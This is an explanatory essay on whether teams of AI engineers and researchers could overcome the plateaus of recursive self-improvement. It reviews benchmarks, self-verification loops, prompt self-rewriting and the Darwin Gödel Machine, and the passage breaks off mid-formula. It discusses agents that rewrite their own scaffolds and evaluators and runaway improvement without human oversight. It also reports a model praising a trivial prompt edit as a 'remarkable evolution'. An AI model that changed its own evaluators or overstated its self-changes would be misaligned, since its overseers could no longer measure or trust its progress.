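# Whether teams of AI engineers and AI researchers could remove the limits on AI self-improvement

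## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. Engineers have since built programs that carry out parts of this process by revising their own answers, training on data they generated, or rewriting their own software. Most of these programs improve for a few rounds and then level off, a pattern that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "rapid asymptotic saturation". One proposal for getting past that point is to give the work to teams of AI software engineers and AI researchers. The teams would design and train better AI engineers, which would then do the same.

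A coding agent is the simplest example of the problem. It is a program built around a language model. It receives a bug report, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and stops when they pass. Because the agent is partly ordinary code, its developers can also have it edit its own files. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes systems that do this. They change the software around the model but not the model itself, and each cycle of changes and tests adds new variants to a population of agents.

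Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first version of an agent solves 20 problems out of a test set of 100. It writes itself a better tool for searching files and solves 35. It rewrites its own instructions and solves 42. The next ten edits raise its score to 43, and the ten after that don't raise it any further. Its developers then ask a group of agents to build a replacement. Some write training code, others choose and run experiments or check the results, and together they produce a new agent with a newly trained model inside it. The new agent may also stall at 43. It may stall at 60, or it may help build its own replacement that stalls at 80, and so on. The dispute is over which of these outcomes to expect, and why.

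### Models, agents and evaluators

The language model inside such an agent is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, describes the usual training sequence. In pretraining, the model predicts text across an enormous body of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. Fine-tuning follows, on narrower material such as examples of instructions and good responses to them. In reinforcement learning, a further kind of tuning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers then normally freeze the weights. A model is frozen as long as its weights stay the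 same, even if everything around it changes.

The scaffold, which some researchers call the harness, is the software around the model, including the written instructions, tools, memory and control code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls a model an agent when the scaffold runs it in a loop rather than having it answer once. In the loop, the model takes an action, sees the result and continues until a stopping rule applies. An agent can read and edit its scaffold like any other text, but the model's weights are unlabelled numbers, and changing them usefully generally requires more training.

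Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). An AI software engineer is an agent that writes, tests and repairs code, including the code of other agents and of training systems. An AI researcher is an agent that chooses or refines research questions, runs experiments and interprets the results. Research direction is the choice of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. It has its own term because it is the part of the work that people most doubt agents can take over.

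An evaluator is whatever determines whether one version is better than another. It can be a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second model acting as judge, or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a system real code and a real bug report. The system succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's tests.

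In a self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to itself or its outputs, an evaluator judges the change, and the system keeps what the evaluator accepts. The loop's ceiling is the best performance it can reach while certain parts of it stay fixed. The loop saturates when gains from further rounds shrink towards zero. Researchers also call a benchmark saturated when models score close to 100% on it, though a system may still be improving in ways the benchmark can no longer measure.

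### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing software into three levels. In self-modification, a program alters its own code without getting better. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection, changing how their code looks but not what it does. In self-improvement, the program gets better at its task but its basic method stays much the same, as when an evolutionary algorithm tunes a program's settings against a known measure of success. The easy gains come early, and later ones are rarer and smaller. In recursive self-improvement, each new version is also better than the original at producing future versions, and the process can replace the original method with a completely different one several times.

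Yampolskiy illustrates the middle level with an optimising compiler, a program that makes code run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no further gain. If the gains multiply, the compiler is about 24% more efficient after two passes and improves little after that. It runs faster but has no new optimisation techniques. Extra hardware does not make a system recursive either. Adding more memory of a type the system already has improves its performance but not its ability to improve itself. Designing a faster type of memory would meet Yampolskiy's definition.

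These levels are slightly harder to tell apart in coding agents, because editing code is their ordinary work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as self-evolution if it persists by altering how the agent solves later tasks, so repairing a customer's program does not count.

The word "self" must also be read loosely when a team builds a successor, the next version of an agent or model, because the builders and the successor are different programs. Genewein and colleagues use the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. Yampolskiy calls recursive improvement direct when a system makes all its own modifications, and indirect when several AI systems, or AI systems and people, do the work together. By this definition, a team of agents building its successor is indirect improvement.

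### Origins of the argument

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed most of the idea, including the teams, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected such machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to rely on speech. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling.

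His better-known passage came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

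The argument starts from a machine that already outdoes every human. Yampolskiy notes that some critics see a catch-22 in this, because starting the process may itself require abilities beyond human ones. The argument also doesn't specify how much better each new machine will be. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the last, improvements can continue forever without the total gain exceeding 22%. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version Yampolskiy summarises, made explicit the missing assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design the next generation. He called this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, and each AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, repeating the step leads to superintelligence.

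Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, approached the matter from the side of the evaluator, with a design that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. The machine's starting program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the possible environments and the program's own code. It goes through pairs, each consisting of some replacement code and a candidate proof, and looks for a proof of one theorem: that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. In the standard case, utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life at time T:

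u(t) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. The machine does not automatically take the first small gain it finds, because "leaving the program as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later.

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines as a variant of exhaustive search, which he considers infeasible in practice. Today's coding agents use the other approach he describes, which is to engineer a replacement and test it. A test takes far less work than a proof, but a bad change can pass it.

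### The five premises

The argument for teams of AI engineers does without Good's ultraintelligent machine and without Schmidhuber's proofs. It rests on these premises:

1. Present loops level off because some part of them stays fixed.
2. AI agents can change that part, whether it is the scaffold or the model.
3. A team of agents can do more than its best member.
4. The team can tell a better successor from a worse one.
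5. A better engineer eases the next improvement by more than the rising difficulty and cost hold it back.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes. In the invented example, the model and the test set were both frozen, and either could explain the stall at 43. *Hyperagents* (2026) points to another possible cause, the part of the system that makes the improvements. Most self-improving systems have a fixed upper layer that modifies a lower one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, a handwritten step produces the instructions for each improvement and never changes. The premise fails wherever a loop levels off for some other reason, such as a task that leaves no room for improvement. Yampolskiy remarks that a program that plays checkers perfectly cannot improve any further.

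Changing a scaffold, which premise 2 requires agents to do in some cases, takes an edit and a test run. Changing a model takes data, training code, experiments and a great deal of computing, and it requires AI researchers as well as AI software engineers. The fixed part may also turn out to be the evaluator, which agents can rewrite too. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator bounded self-refinement; this process converges, and people can measure it. They call the process open-ended when the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, which leaves no fixed standard outside the system.

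Premise 3 requires a team to achieve things that its best member could not achieve alone. Speed is not enough, since a hundred copies of an agent can finish a hundred separate chores sooner than one copy would without any of them solving a harder problem. Genewein and colleagues describe how division of labour might meet this requirement and how the gains might compound. Specialised agents use fewer resources, which leaves more for additional agents and finer specialisation, and the collective grows more capable. They call this cooperative recursive self-improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses groups in a simpler way, with a group of parent agents sharing its experience and jointly producing the next group, whereas earlier systems kept lines of descent separate. However, copies of one model may share the same blind spots, in which case a larger team would only repeat the same mistake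 more often.

Premise 4 is about the evaluator. "Better" always means better according to some evaluator, so a team with a faulty one can produce many generations of systems that seem to improve by its own measure but don't. Evaluation is harder for general-purpose systems, because a change can raise performance in one area and lower it in another, and it gets harder as systems become more able. Genewein and colleagues ask how anyone could build fast, reliable measures of general ability for systems that exceed human ability, and they regard this "Evaluation Problem" as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

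Premise 5 involves two opposing effects. A better engineer can find the next improvement more easily, but the easy discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones may need larger experiments. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis with the difficulty and resource needs of research added, and growth models give it an exact form. Genewein and colleagues accept that research usually gets harder as a field matures, but point out that a company with enough computing power could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours, whereas training a human researcher takes years. The additional researchers would still have to run the experiments and wait for the results.

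### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who expect AI engineers to overcome the limits on self-improvement may have quite different outcomes in mind. In the most modest, the ceiling rises once, because a team replaces the part that held the loop back and the successor levels off at a higher point. In the example, the stall moves from 43 to 60. This conclusion depends on premises 1 and 2 but not on premise 5. It depends on premise 3 only if no agent could have made the change alone, and on premise 4 only for a single comparison, which people can make if the team cannot.

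A stronger conclusion is that the ceiling rises repeatedly with human help. After each success, another fixed part sets the new ceiling, so premises 1 and 2 must hold for each new part in turn. People can fill gaps by choosing the research direction, judging results or paying for more computing, so premises 3 and 4 have to hold only for people and agents working together. Premise 5 does not have to hold in full, since each step can be smaller or more expensive than the last as long as it is still worth its cost. Anthropic describes a possible future of this type, in which AI systems do much of the development while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recommend such collaboration as a goal because they think it is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone.

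The strongest conclusion is that the ceiling rises repeatedly, and faster each time, without human help. That requires all five premises to hold in every generation, with no person to set direction or catch a wrong verdict. Premise 3 would be unnecessary if a single agent could do the work of a whole laboratory; otherwise, a team has to do it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this version of the hypothesis, in which systems that automate AI research quickly develop more advanced systems, which do the same in turn, creating a runaway feedback loop, perhaps through better software alone.

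However, the claim that AI could improve itself autonomously is separate from the claim that its progress would speed up. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines such AI as a system that, once created, can keep improving itself better than its human creators can improve it. A system could meet that definition and still make less progress with each generation. Premises 1 to 4 would be enough to meet it as long as the gains did not shrink to nothing, and only the claim of acceleration needs premise 5 in full.

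## Why self-improvement levels off

Premise 1 says that current self-improvement loops level off because some part of them stays fixed. There is plenty of evidence that they level off. The cause is harder to establish, because scores can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to a fixed part, and because researchers use "saturation" to mean several different things.

### Four meanings of saturation

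When benchmark scores bunch together near the maximum, a harder test of the same skill can spread them out. The practical maximum is often a little below 100%, since some official answers are wrong. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the maths problems that their models persistently failed to solve and found that more than 30, roughly a tenth, had faulty answer keys.

In a real plateau in ability, the score stays flat well below the maximum, even on new problems of the same kind, and extra attempts turn up few new solutions. Researchers measure the effect of extra attempts with pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If pass@1 has stopped rising but pass@100 is much higher, the system can still produce correct answers but lacks a way of picking them out.

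When gains per unit of cost shrink, a score keeps rising but each further point costs more. If a score rises 3 points every time the computing budget doubles, it will keep rising until it nears the top of the scale, but the tenth 3-point gain will cost 512 times as much as the first. The curve flattens when the score is plotted against money, but it is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of money. A self-improvement loop with this pattern may not be worth running even when it is far from its ceiling.

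Finally, a loop's score can peak and then fall if it runs for too many rounds. This is easy to miss because many loops keep only the changes that raise their score on a particular test, so the score on that test cannot fall. The damage appears on other tests, or as a loss of variety in the system's answers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes one known cause, model collapse, in which successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones and the variety of the training data shrinks. The paper treats model collapse as separate from other limits on self-improvement because it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

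To classify the stall at 43 out of 100 problems in the invented example, the developers would have to test the agent on new problems, give it many attempts at each, record the cost of every round, and keep going for some time after the score stopped rising. Few published experiments do all of this.

### The generation-verification gap

A common type of loop uses a language model as its own evaluator, on the theory that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, took this loop apart to find out where its gains come from. It has four steps:

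1. The model samples many answers to each question (128 in their experiments).
2. The same model scores each answer, for example by labelling it correct or incorrect, or by reasoning about it and giving a mark out of 10.
3. A program discards the answers with low scores.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the remaining ones more likely.

The loop then starts again with the new model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 sampled answers are right. The model keeps the 50 it scores highest, and 40 of those are right. Accuracy is 60% before filtering and 80% after it. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the generation-verification gap. In symbols,

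gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that scores them, and J is the average quality of the answers. The expression in square brackets stands for the filtering: û_g is the score from g, and w turns that score into a weight, which is simply 0 or 1 if the program either discards an answer or keeps it. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If training reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, the new model improves on the old one by at least the gap minus ε.

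The gap can be zero because the sampled answers to each question are all equally good or because the scores are unrelated to correctness. Song and colleagues found large differences between tasks and models. On school and competition maths, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every scoring method. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for models of every size, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot check it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, but their gains were large. One with 72 billion weights was right 8.8% of the time before filtering and about 26% after it.

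They then ran the loop repeatedly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with four models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. In the 7-billion model, pass@k rose from round to round when k was small but fell when k was large. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but had lost some of its rarer correct answers. This might happen when, for example, 3 of the 128 answers to a question are right and most of the others share the same mistake. If the model scores the common mistake higher than the right answers, training makes the right answers rarer still, and later rounds may have none left to find.

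Some of the apparent improvement in maths came from better formatting. In two of the models, accuracy rose after the first round by more than the gap could explain, because training had taught them to write answers in the format the marking program expected.

The loop's weights changed in every round, so frozen weights cannot explain why it stopped improving. The available information stayed the same, since the model never received outside feedback on which answers were right. A second experiment also suggests that the evaluator limits improvement. When Song and colleagues used separate models for generating and scoring, a stronger scorer widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to detect. A model that improves at a task therefore needs a better evaluator to keep the gap the same size.

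The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and most of the work used text predictors that had not been further trained to act as assistants. Later experiments have given self-improvement loops some of what this one lacked.

### Loops with correct answers and detailed feedback

EvoCoT's self-improvement loop has the correct final answers from the start. Liu and colleagues collected training problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. The model was given each problem with its answer and wrote a chain of reasoning from one to the other. They kept a chain only if the model could reach the right answer from it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, starting with the whole chain visible and removing steps from the end, one at a time, until the model had to solve the problem from the question alone. The improved model then wrote new chains, and the cycle repeated.

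Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three models peaked in round 2, but it is less clear whether the third round shows a plateau or a decline. Nearly all of the fall in the first row comes from one benchmark, where the score dropped from 42.8 to 36.8. The scores in that row rose slightly on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that match the training problems. Llama's results are more convincing evidence of a decline, because its scores fell by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH.

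The loop stalled at the step where the model writes its own reasoning, because for some problems the model could not construct a valid chain of reasoning even when given the answer. In one case it calculated that a juggler could manage 11 objects after five weeks of practice, when the right answer was 13, and said the answer key was wrong. In another it made the same calculation and then put 13 at the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method helps when a model has the relevant knowledge but reasons poorly with it, and stops helping when the knowledge is missing.

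*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focused on the quality of the feedback and did not change the models' weights. When a model got a problem wrong, a second model (GPT-4.1 mini) explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The second model could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view. The five models tested were three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks included competition maths, graduate-level science and long multiplication.

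Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then slowed sharply. On most tasks it levelled off below the target, which Jiang and colleagues defined as the accuracy of an ideal model that made full use of feedback. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below their targets. In a version of multiplication with unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy. Good feedback helped: one Llama model reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong.

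The models still had room to improve on these benchmarks, since the target allowed for flawed feedback. Jiang and colleagues used another model to sort the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Forcing a model to avoid its earlier wrong answers raised accuracy, but not to the target. The researchers found no link between the failures and the model's confidence, how well known the subject was, or the length of the reasoning required. Different models also got stuck on different problems, so the difficulty of the problems cannot fully explain the failures. The experiment could not have detected a decline in accuracy, because a model never returned to a problem it had solved.

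Outside information therefore isn't enough. The frozen model seems the likely cause, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether further training would make a model better at using feedback. They name it as the most promising next step.

### Loops without an outside score

A loop can also stop because the system decides that it has finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, adopt it, and declare that no further change was worthwhile. The models were asked to write a better version of themselves, asked to make themselves happier, or given no specific task. Each model ran three times under each of these conditions, for a total of 54 runs, most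 with a limit of 20 versions.

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all nine of their runs, usually after a few versions. Grok-4 stopped in six, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped.

None of this measures ability, because the models defined "better" for themselves and no benchmark checked the results. So Stroganov audited a sample of the changes from the runs in which the task was to improve. For each change, he generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new, and had the same model choose between the unlabeled answers. He counted a choice only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

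| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt without any detectable effect on its answers. One change, which it described as a "remarkable evolution", mostly replaced adjectives and headings with synonyms. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, and its prompts grew to thousands of words. The two Claude models made most of their gains in the first version, and their few later changes were as likely to hurt as to help. The samples are small and each model judged its own answers, so the counts are only a rough guide. They still show that a model can keep changing its prompt long after its answers stop improving, and that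 a decision to stop doesn't prove that further improvement was impossible.

Stroganov also found that none of the models' 631 notes explaining their changes and decisions addressed whether a difference between two versions might be random variation in a single test conversation. An evaluator that ignores chance will accept some changes that do nothing and reject some that help.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more basic cause for the stalling of self-improvement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that size can build others at least as complex as itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar threshold. They hypothesize that a system can keep improving without outside help only if it can form, read and use a sufficiently complete description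 of whatever it is improving, a capacity they call introspection. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can work with its own full description, and they use it to construct such a program on paper. They judge that current language models have only partial forms of introspection.

The threshold is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and nobody has a measure of complexity that would locate it. One objection is that human researchers have improved language models for years by changing the training and testing the result, without a complete account of how the weights produce behaviour. A team of agents could do the same if its tests were good enough. The hypothesis applies more naturally to a model that alters itself directly than to a team that trains a successor.

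### The bounded-score argument

Some levelling off follows from arithmetic alone. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider a loop in which every round raises a quality score that runs from 0 to 1. Write V₀ for the starting score and η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on for the gains. Since the score can never exceed 1, the gains cannot add up to more than the room available at the start:

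η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

If a system keeps improving forever but its total gain is finite, the individual gains must shrink towards zero. For example, suppose a system starts at 60 points out of 100 and gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before. Its total gain approaches 10 ÷ (1 − ½) = 20 points, so its score levels off at 80.

The theorem limits the total gain to 40 points but doesn't predict the plateau at 80. The example levels off there, below the limit, only because it halves the gain each round. Under the same limit, a system could gain one point a round for 40 rounds, so the theorem cannot explain why real loops so often stall after two or three rounds.

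In practice, a self-improvement loop may level off well below the top of the scale, but this ceiling may not be fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues link it to the set of edits an agent can reach. The gains shrink to nothing if that set stays the same. Enlarging the set may raise the ceiling, though the gains could still shrink. They suggest that an agent with frozen weights might enlarge the set by rewriting its scaffold, up to a final limit that depends on the weights.

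Quality may not have a maximum. A percentage has one by definition, but shrinking gains in a percentage can still matter. If a system's score goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its gains shrink from 9 points to 0.9, but each round cuts the number of errors by a factor of ten. For long tasks in which a single error is fatal, the second improvement may be worth as much as the first. Other measures, such as the number of useful discoveries a system makes, have no built-in maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that if each round adds at least some fixed amount of quality, quality will eventually exceed any fixed ceiling. A proof checker has confirmed their algebra, but it can't confirm that any real measure of ability behaves this way.

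### Levelling off in coding work

The same researchers tested how quickly gains shrink when a coding agent revises its own work. They gave the agent four rounds on each of 55 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They did five independent runs per bug with each of two models, the stronger Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and each of three kinds of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs. They scored each attempt by the share of tests that passed. In rounds two, three and four, the best score so far rose by an average of 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 percentage points for Sonnet, and 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 for Haiku.

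Two features of the design could produce much of this pattern even if improvement had no ceiling. The averages include bugs that the agent had already fixed, which can only add zeros. The program also stopped working on a bug as soon as its tests passed, so the bugs left for later rounds were fewer and harder. Among bugs with room for improvement, the share on which another round helped also fell for Sonnet, from about 42% to 36% and then 22%. This measure excludes the bugs already fixed, but it does not correct for the greater difficulty of those that remained. The figures are also gains per round, and since many later rounds left the code unchanged, they do not show how much work each gain took. The code got worse in at most 2.9% of cases over these four rounds, so decline was not the problem.

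Changing the model mattered far more than revising the code. When a fix had to pass all tests, Sonnet fixed 71 to 75% of the bugs and Haiku 29 to 38%. This is fairly direct evidence that the model, one of the parts that stay fixed, affects where a loop levels off.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 AI-assisted programming sessions at a software company, containing 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes) in 23 code repositories. Production work, unlike a benchmark, isn't chosen to be nearly solvable, so it should leave more room for improvement. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on, and in the median session the later commits were about half the size of the earlier ones.

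However, commits also shrank during 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, by about 14% from one commit to the next, compared with about 23% in the AI sessions. Programmers make large changes first and small corrections afterwards, whether or not they have reached the limits of their ability. The count of changed lines measures activity, so a session in which the work is nearly finished looks the same as one in which the programmer is stuck. In another test, if the model's ability was the limiting factor, sessions with a more capable model should have kept more of the code they produced. The researchers found no difference between Opus and Sonnet, although developers may have given the stronger model harder work.

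The cause of the levelling off is therefore undecided. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to settle it. It would hold the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold in stages, starting with running tests, then searching code, then writing new tools and keeping them for later rounds. Every round would use the same set of tasks, even after a success. If the plateau rose with each new ability, the fixed set of reachable edits would be a good explanation. If the plateau stayed where it was, or every version slowed down just as human programmers do, another explanation would be needed.

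### What a loop can hold fixed

No single fixed part can account for all of these results. The loop in *Mind the Gap* retrained its weights in every round and still stopped improving. So did the models in *Feedback Friction*, which received outside information in every round. EvoCoT combined retraining with correct answers and improved for only about two rounds. These results fit a loose version of premise 1, in which removing one limit exposes another. However, the experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show which part was decisive in any particular loop.

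*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides a self-improving system into acquiring data, selecting it, training the model, refining answers in use, and evaluating the whole process. Models already do parts of this work. In one example from the survey, a program that used a model to decide which web pages to collect visited only 21% of the pages and kept more than 95% of the training benefit. The scaffold, the method of improvement and the supply of computing power can also stay fixed. The table shows what changing each part would require.

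| Part held fixed | How it can limit the loop | What changing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model cannot use good feedback, as Jiang and colleagues found, or lacks the knowledge a problem requires | Training data, training code, computing power, and experiments to find out which training helps |
| Data | The loop learns only from what the model can already produce, and its answers become less varied | New text, results from running code or experiments, or generated data with a reliable way of filtering it |
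| Evaluator | Scores stop separating good answers from bad as the mistakes become subtler | A stronger or more independent judge, several different checks together, harder tests, and evidence that the new evaluator is more accurate than the old one |
| Scaffold | The agent lacks tools for finding or checking certain changes | Edits to tools, instructions, memory or control code, followed by test runs |
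| Method of improvement | The same procedure proposes and selects every change, including the kinds it handles badly | A new procedure, and trials over many rounds, since a single round reveals little about how well a procedure lasts |
| Computing power | The system can afford only so many attempts, experiments and training runs | More chips, electricity and money, or software that gets more out of the same hardware |

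## Agents that rewrite their own software around an unchanged model

The scaffold is the easiest of these parts for an agent to change. Since 2023, several research groups have let agents rewrite their scaffolds while the weights stayed frozen, and benchmark scores usually rose substantially. It is less clear whether the agents became able to solve new problems or only solved the same ones more reliably. It is also unclear whether they became better at improving agents or only better at coding.

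### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a test. They started from a deliberately simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another that could display or overwrite a whole file but could not change a single line. This agent was the first entry in an archive, a store of all the working agents produced so far. Each iteration then went as follows:

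1. A program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the benchmark's hidden tests. It chooses one general improvement and describes it in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes its child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks. A child that can still edit code attempts 50 more, and the strongest attempt a further 140.
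5. The archive stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In step 1, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four working children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore favours strong agents without returning to the same one forever, and it never gives up on a weak one entirely.

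Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have screened for unsolvable tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. It performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent among those with scores reproduced by the benchmark's maintainers, but worse than the best commercial systems. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run with o3-mini solving the exercises raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

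Human developers already knew many of the practices the agents discovered. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing a piece of text within it. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents and would have been discarded under a rule of keeping only improvements.

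Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. The scores are percentages. The Polyglot column uses a sample of 50 tasks, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive: the latest working agent always edits itself | 23.0 | 14.0 |
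| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Without the archive, one bad edit held back every later version, and the system made almost no progress. Without self-editing, the starting agent made every edit, and scores rose early before the gains tapered off. The full system's lead over this second version is the main evidence that self-editing helped, but Zhang and colleagues give only a single score for each reduced version. They ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as either reduced version, each of which cost about $10,000.

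Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the starting scaffold, so the scaffold was evidently limiting both. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well between models. Its scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, gains small enough to be chance. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

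The agents could edit all of their own code, but not the weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, the archive, or the step in which o1 decided what to change.

### Two predecessors

The oldest of these systems had a much smaller editable part. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, let GPT-4 rewrite one short program, which they called an improver. An improver I takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns what should be a better solution, I(u, s, L). The first version simply asked the model for several candidates and returned the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also work on its own text. Its score for that purpose, the meta-utility, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks D:

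û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

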